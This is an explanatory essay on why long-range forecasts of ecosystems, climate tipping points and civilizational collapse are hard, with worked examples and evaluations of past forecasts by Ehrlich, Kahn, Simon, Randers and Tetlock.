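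Suppose r is 4 and the true population is 0.300, but an ecologist measures it as 0.301. After five years the true population is 0.088 and the forecast is 0.069. After eight years the two values are 0.45 and 0.72, and after ten years they are 0.04 and 0.62. The ecologist knows the equation exactly and nothing in it is random, yet an initial error of a third of a per cent makes the forecast useless within a decade.

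When r is 4, errors double on average at every step. More generally, if errors grow in proportion to e^(λt), a forecast stays useful for about

T = (1/λ) ln(tolerance/initial error)

Mathematicians call λ the Lyapunov exponent, and here it is ln 2, or about 0.69 a year. If the ecologist starts with an error of 0.001 and can tolerate one of 0.1, T is about 6.6 years. Counting a thousand times more accurately adds only (ln 1,000)/(ln 2), or about ten years, and adding another ten would take another thousandfold improvement.

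Some real ecosystems behave like this. Elisa Benincà and colleagues kept plankton from the Baltic Sea in a laboratory tank for more than six years under constant conditions. The population of each species kept fluctuating, and the researchers could predict the changes only 15 to 30 days ahead. In 2022 Tanya Rogers and colleagues found signs of chaos in about a third of 172 records of wild populations. These signs were most common among plankton and insects and least common among birds and mammals.

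In *The ecological forecast horizon* (2015), Owen Petchey and colleagues proposed that ecologists routinely measure how far ahead their forecasts are good enough to use. In their simulations of a chaotic population, errors in either the assumed growth rate or the initial count shortened this horizon. A better count therefore helps little when the growth rate is the main unknown.

Brian Beckage, Louis Gross and Stuart Kauffman argued in *The limits to prediction in ecological systems* (2011) that even a perfect model would be of limited use for predicting ecosystems. They think ecosystems are probably "computationally irreducible", meaning that nobody can find out their state in a hundred years without working through all the steps in between. They also use Kauffman's argument that nobody can list in advance the ways of life that evolution will make possible. This is a theoretical case rather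 than a measured limit, and a shortcut would not always improve forecasts anyway. When r is 4 in May's equation, a formula gives the population in any future year directly, but it forecasts no better than calculating each year in turn, because it doubles the initial error for every year it skips.

Some quantities in a chaotic system can be predicted further ahead than others. Nobody can forecast the population in May's equation fifty years ahead, but over a long period it will average 0.5 and exceed 0.9 in about a fifth of years.

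Nobody has measured a Lyapunov exponent for human society. Whether a particular war breaks out may well depend on details too small for anyone to record. But world population has followed a smooth curve for decades, and demographers have predicted it to within a few per cent over such periods, which would be impossible if it were as chaotic as plankton populations in a tank. Chaos is therefore probably not the main reason forecasts of the next few centuries are unreliable.

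### Dating a tipping point

A tipping point is a threshold past which a system moves to another state and does not readily return. The most closely studied candidate is the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), in which warm surface water flows north, cools, sinks and returns south at depth. The current also carries salt, which makes the northern water dense enough to sink. If the current weakens, it carries less salt north, which weakens it further, and beyond some point it might shut down.

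Researchers hope to detect such a threshold in advance by watching how a system recovers from small disturbances. As the threshold approaches, the system should stray further after each disturbance and return more slowly, like a ball in a bowl that is becoming shallower. In a record of temperatures or currents, this would appear as larger fluctuations and a closer resemblance between each month and the one before.

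Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, turned these warning signs into a date. In their model, if d is the distance to the threshold, the rate of recovery α and the variance of the fluctuations are

α = 2√(A·d)

variance = σ²/(2α)

where A sets the time scale and σ the strength of the disturbances. When d falls to a quarter of its original value, recovery takes twice as long and the variance doubles. One can therefore work backwards from the variance to d, draw a straight line through the results and extend it to zero.

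Continuous measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so the Ditlevsens used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute. To remove the effect of global warming, they subtracted twice the rise in the global average sea surface temperature. They assumed d had been shrinking steadily since 1924. The table shows their estimates of when d reaches zero.

| Version | Tipping year | 95% interval |
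|---|---|---|
| Preprint, April 2023 | 2057 | 2034–2128 |
| As published, July 2023 | 2057 | 2025–2095 |
| After correction | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| After correction, subtracting the global average once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |

*CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2024) reports that a coding error changed the date by eight years. Subtracting the global average twice instead of once changes it far more, by 58 years. The Ditlevsens subtract it twice because the result agrees better with other estimates of the current since 1957. But their 95 per cent intervals come from 1,000 simulated histories that all follow their model. The intervals show how much chance fluctuations could shift the date if the model is right, and do not account for the possibility that it is wrong.

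*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on 10,000 records generated from an artificial system that has no tipping point. The method predicted a tipping date for every record, because it assumes that a threshold exists and so can't show that there is none.

They then applied the method to the real ocean using three temperature datasets. The same index gave dates from the 2000s to the 3000s, and other common indices of the circulation gave some dates after 4700. One of the datasets comes in 200 versions that reflect its uncertainties, and for some indices almost a quarter of these gave no tipping date. One problem is that few ships measured the North Atlantic in the nineteenth century. The statistical methods that fill the gaps also smooth the early part of the record, so the fluctuations seem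 to grow as real measurements replace estimates. In the dataset the Ditlevsens used, this growth is at least partly artificial.

This criticism weakens the predicted date more than the claim that the circulation may be losing stability, which Niklas Boers, one of Ben-Yami's co-authors, still thinks is possible. Boers (2026), in *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation*, examined 27 climate models' simulations of the period since 1850. None showed the slower recovery seen in observed sea temperatures, so the processes in those models that don't involve the circulation can't explain the observed change. The argument is reasonable, but it can't rule out a process missing from the models or a flaw in the old measurements.

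Researchers who rely on climate models also disagree about the danger of the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) collapsing. *Substantial Risk of 21st Century AMOC Tipping even under Moderate Climate Change* (van Westen, Vanderborght and colleagues, 2024) uses a physical indicator to put the chance of tipping this century above 50 per cent with moderate emissions and at 90 per cent or more with high ones. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* (Mehling, Bellomo and colleagues, 2026) finds no abrupt or irreversible collapse before 2300, even with high emissions and large amounts of meltwater from Greenland. In *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the simulated current fell from 17 to 6 million cubic metres a second as the world warmed by 7°C, then recovered as the world cooled. The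 last two studies used versions of the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

It isn't clear whether the threshold for the Atlantic circulation is a temperature or a rate of warming. *For Atlantic Circulation, a Faster Path to Slower Warming is Critical* (Sinclair, 2026) quotes a recent paper's estimate of 4°C of global warming, with a range from 1.4 to 8°C. At 0.2°C a decade, the world would take 330 years to warm from the bottom of that range to the top. Sinclair argues that there may be no meaningful fixed temperature, because the circulation's stability depends on how fast the climate is changing. But when Guo and colleagues doubled and tripled the rate of emissions in simulations, the circulation weakened by almost the same amount for each degree of warming.

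Even a correct model might not settle whether a given system will tip. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) points out that when conditions change quickly, two nearly identical simulations can show the same warning signs and end differently. Researchers also cannot check prediction methods against earlier cases, as they can with earthquakes, because people have never pushed these climate systems past a threshold and recorded the result. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61 specialists who met in June 2026 broadly agreed that the Atlantic circulation will weaken and that statistical warning signs are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. They disagreed about whether the circulation has already weakened.

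Better data would help here, but slowly. A review, *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic*, cites an estimate that detecting a decline in the Atlantic overturning circulation takes 29 to 67 years of direct measurements, a point that would be reached between 2033 and 2071. Warning of a collapse could take much longer. In the model used in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014), the signs appeared up to 250 years before the collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

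### Planetary boundaries

In 2009, Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed the planetary boundaries framework, the best-known attempt to set limits for the whole Earth despite such uncertainty. It aims to set a safe limit for each of nine processes, including climate change, species loss and fertilizer use. By 2025, its proponents thought people had crossed seven of the nine limits.

Critics object that many of the limits do not correspond to any known threshold. José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm argued in 2018 that nobody had shown a global tipping point for biodiversity, and that a supposedly safe limit could encourage people to destroy nature until they reached it. Field evidence partly supports them. In 2020 Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues analysed more than 4,600 measured effects of environmental change on natural communities and rarely found thresholds; damage mostly increased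 with the pressure. But they also showed with simulated data that ordinary variation can easily hide a real threshold. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) adds that most studies of the subject use models, because long and reliable records are rare.

Theory can sometimes suggest where a threshold lies. Solé and Levin (2022), in *Ecological complexity and the biosphere*, compare a forest to a grid of squares with or without trees. If the wooded squares are scattered at random on a large square grid, the forest breaks up into separate patches when their share falls below about 59 per cent. Patch sizes in real tropical forests follow the pattern that theory predicts near such a threshold. This is good evidence that the forests are fragmenting, but people do not clear land at random, and we cannot tell from a forest's break-up when its species will disappear.

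Rockström and colleagues replied to Montoya that a boundary differs from a threshold. They place a boundary at the cautious end of a range in which they think serious harm becomes more likely. For carbon dioxide, the range is 350 to 450 parts per million. The atmosphere passed 350 in about 1988 and, at recent rates, will pass 450 in the mid-2030s. *Safe and just Earth system boundaries*, a related framework, shows the uncertainty more clearly by giving limits at several levels of likelihood.

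This defence is convincing, but it means that a boundary, like a speed limit, depends partly on how much risk people will accept. Crossing a boundary is a reason for concern, but it does not show that collapse will follow.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike an ocean current, a society can respond to predictions about it. A prediction that changes the behaviour it is about is called reflexive. It is self-fulfilling if the change helps to make it true, and self-defeating if the change helps to make it false. The sociologist Robert Merton's 1948 example of a self-fulfilling prediction is a sound bank that fails because a rumour of its failure leads depositors to withdraw their money. A warning of a water shortage is self-defeating if it persuades a city to build a reservoir in time to prevent the shortage.

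Forecasters can sometimes allow for the reaction. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a correct public forecast can exist even when people respond to it. Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p of famine, governments store more grain the higher p is, and the true probability becomes

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p

With no forecast, the risk is 80 per cent. If the forecaster announces 80 per cent, the risk falls to 32 per cent and the forecast is wrong. If the forecaster announces 50 per cent, the risk falls to 50 per cent and the forecast is correct. A correct forecast always exists if the risk changes smoothly with the forecast, because the graph of risk against forecast must then cross the line where the two are equal.

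However, the forecaster must know f to find the point, and nobody knows how governments would react to a credible forecast of global collapse. Records of past reactions are a poor guide, since people may trust forecasters less after a false alarm or more after a disaster. Merton's bank poses a further difficulty because it survives if depositors believe it is safe and fails if they believe it will fail. Either forecast is correct if people believe it, so a forecaster cannot tell from any amount of data about the bank's loans which will come true.

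The warning about the ozone layer is the clearest case of one that worked. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later strengthened it, ending nearly all production of these gases. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

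Most of the ozone is still there, which could mean either that the chemists exaggerated or that their warning worked. To tell which, we have to check each step between the warning and the outcome. People acted, and emissions of CFCs fell steeply. Chlorine in the upper atmosphere then stopped rising and began to decline, as the theory implied it should. The damage had begun before anyone acted, so the danger was real. Paul Newman and colleagues calculated in 2009 that if CFC production had kept growing by 3 per cent a year, two thirds of the world's ozone would have gone by 2065. That figure comes from a model, but scientists could test the model's chemistry against the real atmosphere.

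The warning was still a poor forecast of the details. Before 1985, scientists expected ozone to decline gradually over many decades, and nobody had predicted a hole over Antarctica. Governments could stop causing the damage without knowing where it would appear.

The fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 is harder to judge. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. But little also went wrong in countries that had prepared much less. This suggests that the danger was smaller than many people had feared, though those countries may have benefited from software that others had repaired.

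Forecasts of global collapse are difficult to test because there is no second world that ignored the warnings to compare with ours. Tom Murphy writes on Do the Math that nothing would give him greater joy than for people to heed his warnings and prove him wrong. If civilization is thriving in 2100, his readers could say that it heeded the warning, and his critics could say that there was never much danger. To make his forecast testable, Murphy would have to state in advance how much people would need to change, and by when, to avoid a collapse.

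### Why climate models do better

Some long-range forecasts of global warming have been accurate. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with later temperatures, and ten were consistent with the observations. The paper also compared projected and observed warming relative to the change in greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. This separates errors about how the climate responds from errors about how much people would emit. By that measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations.

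The climate scientist James Hansen's middle scenario of 1988 projected about 50% more warming than occurred, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many CFCs. His model responded to these gases in roughly the right way, but the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, prevented much of the expected increase in CFCs.

Long-range climate projections are possible even though weather is chaotic and can be forecast only about two weeks ahead. This is because the Earth's average temperature depends mainly on the balance between the energy it absorbs and the energy it radiates away. The population in May's equation likewise has a stable average, although no single year is predictable. Climate models are less reliable for rainfall in a particular region, and their projections of the Atlantic circulation differ.

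Emissions are harder to predict because they depend on technology and politics. Researchers have often used a high scenario, SSP5-8.5, in which the world keeps expanding its use of fossil fuels and probably warms by 3.3 to 5.7°C by 2100. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the next generation of climate models, now consider emissions that high implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent trends. In 2025 the United Nations estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming.

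Some of this improvement is a reaction to forecasts, since governments adopted climate policies partly because of scientists' projections. The improvement also affects the Ditlevsens' date for the Atlantic circulation, which assumes that the system keeps approaching its threshold at a constant rate. Ben-Yami and colleagues note that only the high-emissions scenario SSP5-8.5 would continue the past trend in the warming effect of carbon dioxide. With lower emissions, the climate might reach a threshold decades later or never.

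### The tumbling rock

In Do the Math's *The Ball Comes to Rest*, Murphy argues that an outcome can be predictable even when the path to it is not. If someone hits a golf ball in a room full of concrete and glass, nobody can say what it will break, but it will certainly stop within seconds. A rock bouncing down a mountainside also takes an unpredictable path before coming to rest. Murphy thinks modernity will come to rest too, and that those who say "it hasn't happened yet" are avoiding the evidence.

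He is right that a destination can be predictable when the path is not. The rock's destination is predictable because its combined energy of motion and height can only decrease. If each bounce removes 30 per cent of a ball's energy, less than a thousandth is left after twenty bounces, whatever it has hit. A destination is therefore predictable if the motion requires some quantity that runs down and is never replenished.

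Coal and oil meet these conditions, so burning them at anything like today's rate has to end. Growth in energy use must also end, because of the limit on waste heat. Both forecasts are about the eventual outcome, and they hold whatever technology people invent.

Unlike a rock, society as a whole keeps receiving energy from the Sun. In this respect it is more like a river, whose eddies are also unpredictable but which keeps flowing as long as rain falls on the hills. Whether a technological society could live on sunlight and recycled materials is a serious question, and Murphy has serious reasons for doubting it, but the comparison with a rock does not add to them.

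"Rest" can also mean different things. A tumbling rock is certain to stop, but it may stop on a ledge after two metres or at the bottom of the valley. If rest means the end of growth in population and energy use, Murphy's conclusion is secure, and many optimists would accept it. But Murphy also means that the modern way of life will disappear, and for that he needs evidence that societies could not stop growing and still keep it.

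Murphy's evidence includes falling birth rates, poorer ores, exhausted soils and declining wildlife. He suggests that economies could collapse once population starts to fall. But he also writes of population decline that "we don't know how it plays out", which is hard to reconcile with certainty about where it ends.

Murphy's strongest evidence is the decline of wildlife. He writes that numbers of fish, insects and birds are falling by 1 or 2 per cent a year, which would leave between 13 and 37 per cent of them after a century. Like the optimists he criticizes, he is extending a recent trend. He could fairly reply that growth must stop eventually, while a decline can continue to zero. But the rate of decline could change, as the rate of deforestation has, and nobody knows how much wildlife a society can lose before it fails.

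Murphy first wrote that modernity would come to rest in about a century, then corrected this to say that it would probably have mostly stopped by then but might take millennia to stop completely. He can estimate how far a rock will roll down a mountainside from its speed, the slope below it, and other rocks he has watched. He has much less basis for estimating how long modernity will take to stop, because nobody has watched another industrial civilization slow down.

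## How past forecasts of collapse and success have fared

Many forecasts about the future of industrial civilization have passed their deadlines, so we can check them against what happened, even though there are no earlier industrial civilizations to compare ours with. To tell whether the forecasters were overconfident, we need many forecasts, clear criteria for deciding which came true, and a way to score them.

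### Scoring a forecaster

The most common measure is the Brier score. If f is the probability that a forecaster gave an event, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is

(f − x)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 90 per cent chance to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.81, while someone who gives it 20 per cent scores 0.04. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25 each time.

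Suppose a forecaster calls 100 events 90 per cent likely and 70 of them happen. The average score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25, which is no better than answering 50 per cent throughout. Saying 70 per cent each time would have earned 0.21. More generally, if events of some kind happen with frequency p, a forecaster who always answers f scores on average

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the penalty for poor calibration. It is zero only when the stated probability equals the true frequency, so stating a probability that is too high or too low makes the expected score worse.

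A forecast about the fate of civilization has only one outcome, which is too few to test the forecaster's calibration. We can instead look at the same person's smaller forecasts with earlier deadlines, at the record of others who reasoned the same way, or at whether the forecaster does better than a simple rule such as "nothing will change". These are imperfect substitutes, because skill at predicting wheat harvests, for example, may not carry over to predicting the end of civilization.

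### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who lost the bet on metal prices to Julian Simon, forecast disaster for more than fifty years, and many writers revisited his first warnings after he died in March 2026. *The Population Bomb*, which he wrote with his wife Anne Ehrlich in 1968, opens with the claim that the battle to feed humanity is over. Wein (2026), in *The bomb that fizzled*, quotes the forecast that follows, that "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death" during the 1970s and that emergency programmes could no longer prevent this.

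Ehrlich forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade, in countries such as Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, killed a few million, so even if "hundreds of millions" is read as only 200 million, his forecast was too high by a factor of perhaps fifty. He also wrote that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. India's population grew by more than 150 million in those years, and the country came close to growing all its own grain, largely because farmers planted new high-yielding wheat and rice. This change had begun by the time his book came out. India's 1968 wheat harvest was about a third larger than any before it.

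Ehrlich defended the book in a 2011 Los Angeles Times interview, *Paul R. Ehrlich*. He estimated that 200 to 400 million people had died of hunger and related diseases since 1968. That is between 5 and 9 million a year over 43 years, whereas the forecast required at least 20 million a year from starvation alone. He added that half a billion of the world's 3.5 billion people were hungry when he wrote the book, and about a billion of 7 billion in 2011. By these figures, the number of hungry people doubled while their share of the population stayed at one in seven.

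Ehrlich also said that critics had mistaken scenarios for predictions. He called the scenarios stories to make people think. The book does contain scenarios, but the sentence about the 1970s is not one of them. Ehrlich had written that the deaths would come whatever programmes people started, so the sentence was also not a warning that led people to prevent the harm, as the one about the ozone layer did.

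The failure of this forecast does not refute Ehrlich's later ones. The NESS's *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) makes this point but calls the failure a cause for scepticism, since he may have kept the same false premises. In 2018 he described collapse as "a near certainty within decades", according to The Daily Climate's *Paul Ehrlich*. In 2023 he told the television programme *60 Minutes* that the next few decades would bring the end of the kind of civilization we are used to, a remark quoted in Daily Friend's hostile obituary, *Rot in perdition, Paul R. Ehrlich* (2026). When viewers brought up his record, he answered that his work had always passed peer review, according to the Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich’s Population Bomb*. Reviewers can check a forecaster's data and reasoning, but not whether the forecast will come true.

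### Ten per cent, one per cent and "inevitably"

Ehrlich sometimes gave odds. In the 2011 interview he put the chance of preventing the collapse of civilization at 15 per cent, "if we work at it really hard". In January 2013 he and Anne Ehrlich wrote in *Can a Collapse of Global Civilization be Avoided?*, published in a Royal Society journal, that a global collapse "appears likely". A month later, in *The Food Threat to Human Civilization*, a Project Syndicate article for general readers, they put the odds of avoiding a collapse driven by starvation at 10 per cent and hoped to raise them to 11. They reported that James Brown, the ecologist who had compared energy use and GDP across countries, thought the odds of sustaining civilization were about 1 per cent and hoped to raise them to 1.1.

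About a year later, on the blog of MAHB, an environmental alliance based at Stanford, the Ehrlichs wrote that Brown "might have been optimistic". Their reasons included new studies of crop yields, rising tension between the great powers, and a 1 per cent rise in the projected population for 2050. In three years their estimate had fallen from 15 per cent to apparently less than 1, a very large change for evidence of this kind. The estimates seem to be based on how worried they were rather than on any calculation.

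The forecasts are also hard to score, because they lack a precise deadline and a definition of collapse. Suppose the deadline is 2063, fifty years after the article. If civilization has not collapsed by then, the Ehrlichs' 90 per cent chance of collapse will get a Brier score of 0.81 and Brown's 99 per cent will get 0.98. These scores are close, although Brown's odds of collapse were eleven times as high. The logarithmic score is −ln q, where q is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome. It separates the forecasts better, giving the Ehrlichs 2.3 and Brown 4.6.

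In *The Human Ecology of Overshoot* (2023), William Rees, an ecologist who helped invent the ecological footprint, argues that people, like other species, tend to multiply and consume whatever they can reach. Fossil fuels removed the checks that used to hold people back, and he expects the resulting boom to end in a bust. In the abstract he writes that the economy "will inevitably contract" and that a major population "correction" will come this century, but in the introduction he writes only that present trends "may well" bring this about if nobody addresses them.

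"May well" is compatible with a probability of 40 per cent, which would score 0.16 if no correction comes by 2100. "Inevitably" means 100 per cent, which would score 1, the worst possible result. Rees doesn't say how large a correction has to be, but he equates it with the collapse of civilization, so the slight decline in population that the UN projects before 2100 would not count.

Rees objects that demographers project births and deaths as if the environment will go on supporting everyone. This criticism is fair, and it means the UN's figures could turn out much too high. But to call the correction inevitable, Rees would have to know that the environment will fail badly enough, and soon enough, to cause one. His evidence of damage, such as the 70 per cent decline in seabirds between 1950 and 2010, shows that people are degrading ecosystems, but not how much degradation a society can survive.

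### Randers's forecast for 2052

Jørgen Randers, who had worked on *The Limits to Growth*, made forecasts specific enough to check in his 2012 book *2052*. He expected no global collapse before 2052. He thought world population would peak at about 8.1 billion shortly after 2040, because people moving to cities would have fewer children.

The population passed 8.1 billion in about 2023 and was 8.3 billion by March 2026, according to Wein. The world added a billion people in roughly a dozen years, whereas Randers had expected this to take nearly thirty. He may still have been right to expect a peak much earlier than most demographers then did, since their projections have moved in his direction. Rees cites two scenarios from Earth4All, a project Randers later worked on. The population peaks at about 8.7 billion in the early 2050s in one, and at 8.4 billion in the early 2040s in the more hopeful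 one. At the present rate of growth, it will pass 8.4 billion within about two years.

Other parts of the forecast can't be judged yet. Randers expected carbon dioxide emissions from energy to peak around 2030 and warming to reach about 2°C by 2052. Emissions were still rising in 2025, and warming may well reach 2°C before 2052.

### Kahn, Simon and progress without end

The American strategist Herman Kahn was the best-known optimist of the 1960s and 1970s. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. The list included pocket telephones and home computers, but also human hibernation, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002 and found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication had come true, compared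 with fewer than half in other fields. If "very likely" meant 90 per cent, a success rate of one half would give an average Brier score of 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent throughout.

In 1970 Kahn predicted that Japan, whose economy had been growing by about 10 per cent a year, would probably overtake the United States in income per head by around 1990 and in total output by around 2000. The first prediction came true at market exchange rates. Then Japan's growth stalled, and in 2000 its total output was about half of America's.

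Kahn's most ambitious forecast, in *The Next 200 Years* (1976), written with two colleagues, described a world in 2176 with 15 billion people and an average income of $20,000 at 1975 prices. They allowed for a population anywhere from 7.5 to 30 billion. They also expected population growth to slow because richer people would want fewer children, which has so far proved more accurate than Ehrlich's predictions of famine. But like Ehrlich, Kahn presented his forecast as a scenario, which makes it hard to say what would count as a failure.

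Simon made an even bolder forecast in the 1990s, that material life would keep improving "for most people, in most countries, most of the time, indefinitely". This has mostly held for the first thirty years. Average life expectancy has risen from about 65 to 73, and far fewer children die young. But because the forecast says "most" three times, a long depression or a terrible regional war would not refute it, and no amount of success can confirm that the improvement will continue indefinitely.

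Simon also wrote in 1995 that people already had the technology to supply an ever-growing population for the next 7 billion years. If the 5.7 billion people of 1995 increased by 1 per cent a year, they would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, about 10^80, in roughly 16,000 years. Growth could continue for billions of years only if it were too slow for anyone to notice.

The engineer Michael Kelly published a similarly confident reply to the Ehrlichs' journal article in 2013, titled *Why a collapse of global civilization will be avoided*. He complained that they had left out the progress people were making on population, consumption and climate. The complaint is reasonable, but progress so far supports the claim that collapse may be avoided much better than the claim that it will be.

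### The bet on five metals

The bet between Simon and Ehrlich was more precise than most of these forecasts. In 1980 Simon offered to let his opponents choose any raw materials and any period longer than a year. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less.

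The metals became 58 per cent cheaper during the decade, even though the world's population grew by more than 800 million, and Ehrlich had to send Simon a cheque for $576.07. The result was partly due to timing. The bet began after a decade of high commodity prices and covered a deep recession and the failure of an international agreement that had propped up the price of tin.

Economists have since worked out who would have won the bet in other decades. In a 2010 study, Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski examined every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won a little over 60 per cent of the time. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy repeated the exercise in 2020, measuring the prices against wages rather than other prices, and found that Simon would have won about 70 per cent of the time. Both results can be right because wages have risen faster than prices,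 so a metal can become more expensive relative to other goods while a worker needs fewer hours to earn the money for it. The ten-year periods in these studies also overlap heavily. A century contains about ninety of them but only ten that don't overlap, which is a small sample.

Even a decisive win would have settled only a small part of the dispute, because metal prices do not measure hunger or species loss. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature and the amount of farmland per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy, and the two sides could not agree on what would count as decline.

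### What old forecasts can teach

People arguing about whether long-range forecasting works usually cite a few successes or failures. Luke Muehlhauser looked for better evidence in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review of forecasting ten or more years ahead for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, but found it difficult to learn much from the record of past forecasts.

Some old forecasts are precise enough to check. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. Others are too vague. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but didn't say how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Most forecasts gave no probabilities, and few studies compared them with a simple rule, so it is hard to tell whether the successful ones were impressive or easy.

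Vaguely worded forecasts can mislead the people who act on them. Before the 1961 invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, American military chiefs told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but Kennedy seems to have found it encouraging.

Muehlhauser commissioned a study of more than 400 old forecasts, but it scored some of them wrongly. In 1978 one forecaster predicted that 55.2 per cent of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990. The actual figure was fairly close, at 58.5 per cent. The study still counted the forecast as a failure, because it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, and employment had already reached 55 per cent in 1985.

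### Twenty-five years of bombs and borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades scoring political experts' forecasts, wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence they could predict anything ten years ahead beyond the very obvious. But he already had some longer forecasts, and the last of the 25-year ones came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

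Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to test a nuclear weapon and declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about border changes. Some of the forecasters specialized in these subjects and the others were well-informed generalists. The table shows some average 25-year forecasts from the team's reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024).

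| Country | Specialists | Generalists | Declared nuclear power by 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |

Over all three periods, the specialists' forecasts about nuclear weapons were more accurate than the generalists', with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. In 97 per cent of random pairings of a country that went nuclear with one that did not, a specialist's 25-year forecast was higher for the country that went nuclear. The figure for 5-year forecasts was only slightly higher. On borders, the specialists did no better than the generalists, and both groups' accuracy fell more steeply as they forecast further ahead. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that a nuclear programme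 depends on a few well-understood conditions, whereas borders change for many different reasons.

These results refute the claim that nobody can forecast political events 25 years ahead. But the samples were very small, with only four nuclear specialists in 1988. Tetlock also chose questions about things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and his team says the forecasters answered easy questions in a calm period of history. The nuclear specialists could also learn from countries that had acquired nuclear weapons before 1988, while people who forecast the collapse of industrial civilization have no past cases to learn from.

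### The tournament on existential risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people tried to forecast catastrophes directly. Some were experts on subjects such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or artificial intelligence (AI), and the rest were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally read another team's arguments. The institute paid them for accurate forecasts and for arguments that persuaded others.

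The participants estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and the chance of human extinction. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median estimates for the period up to 2100:

| | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this would be puzzling if people were carefully weighing evidence, but not if they were looking for confirmation of their views on questions where no result was likely to embarrass them soon. Participants who worried more about one danger also tended to worry more about the others, although the evidence on AI has little to do with the evidence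 on pandemics.

The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a particular interest in such risks, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The format in which people answer can also affect their estimates. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The institute's staff expected a smaller effect among practised forecasters, but they had not tested this in the tournament.

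By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. In July 2025, AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3 per cent and the experts 8.6 per cent. Machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

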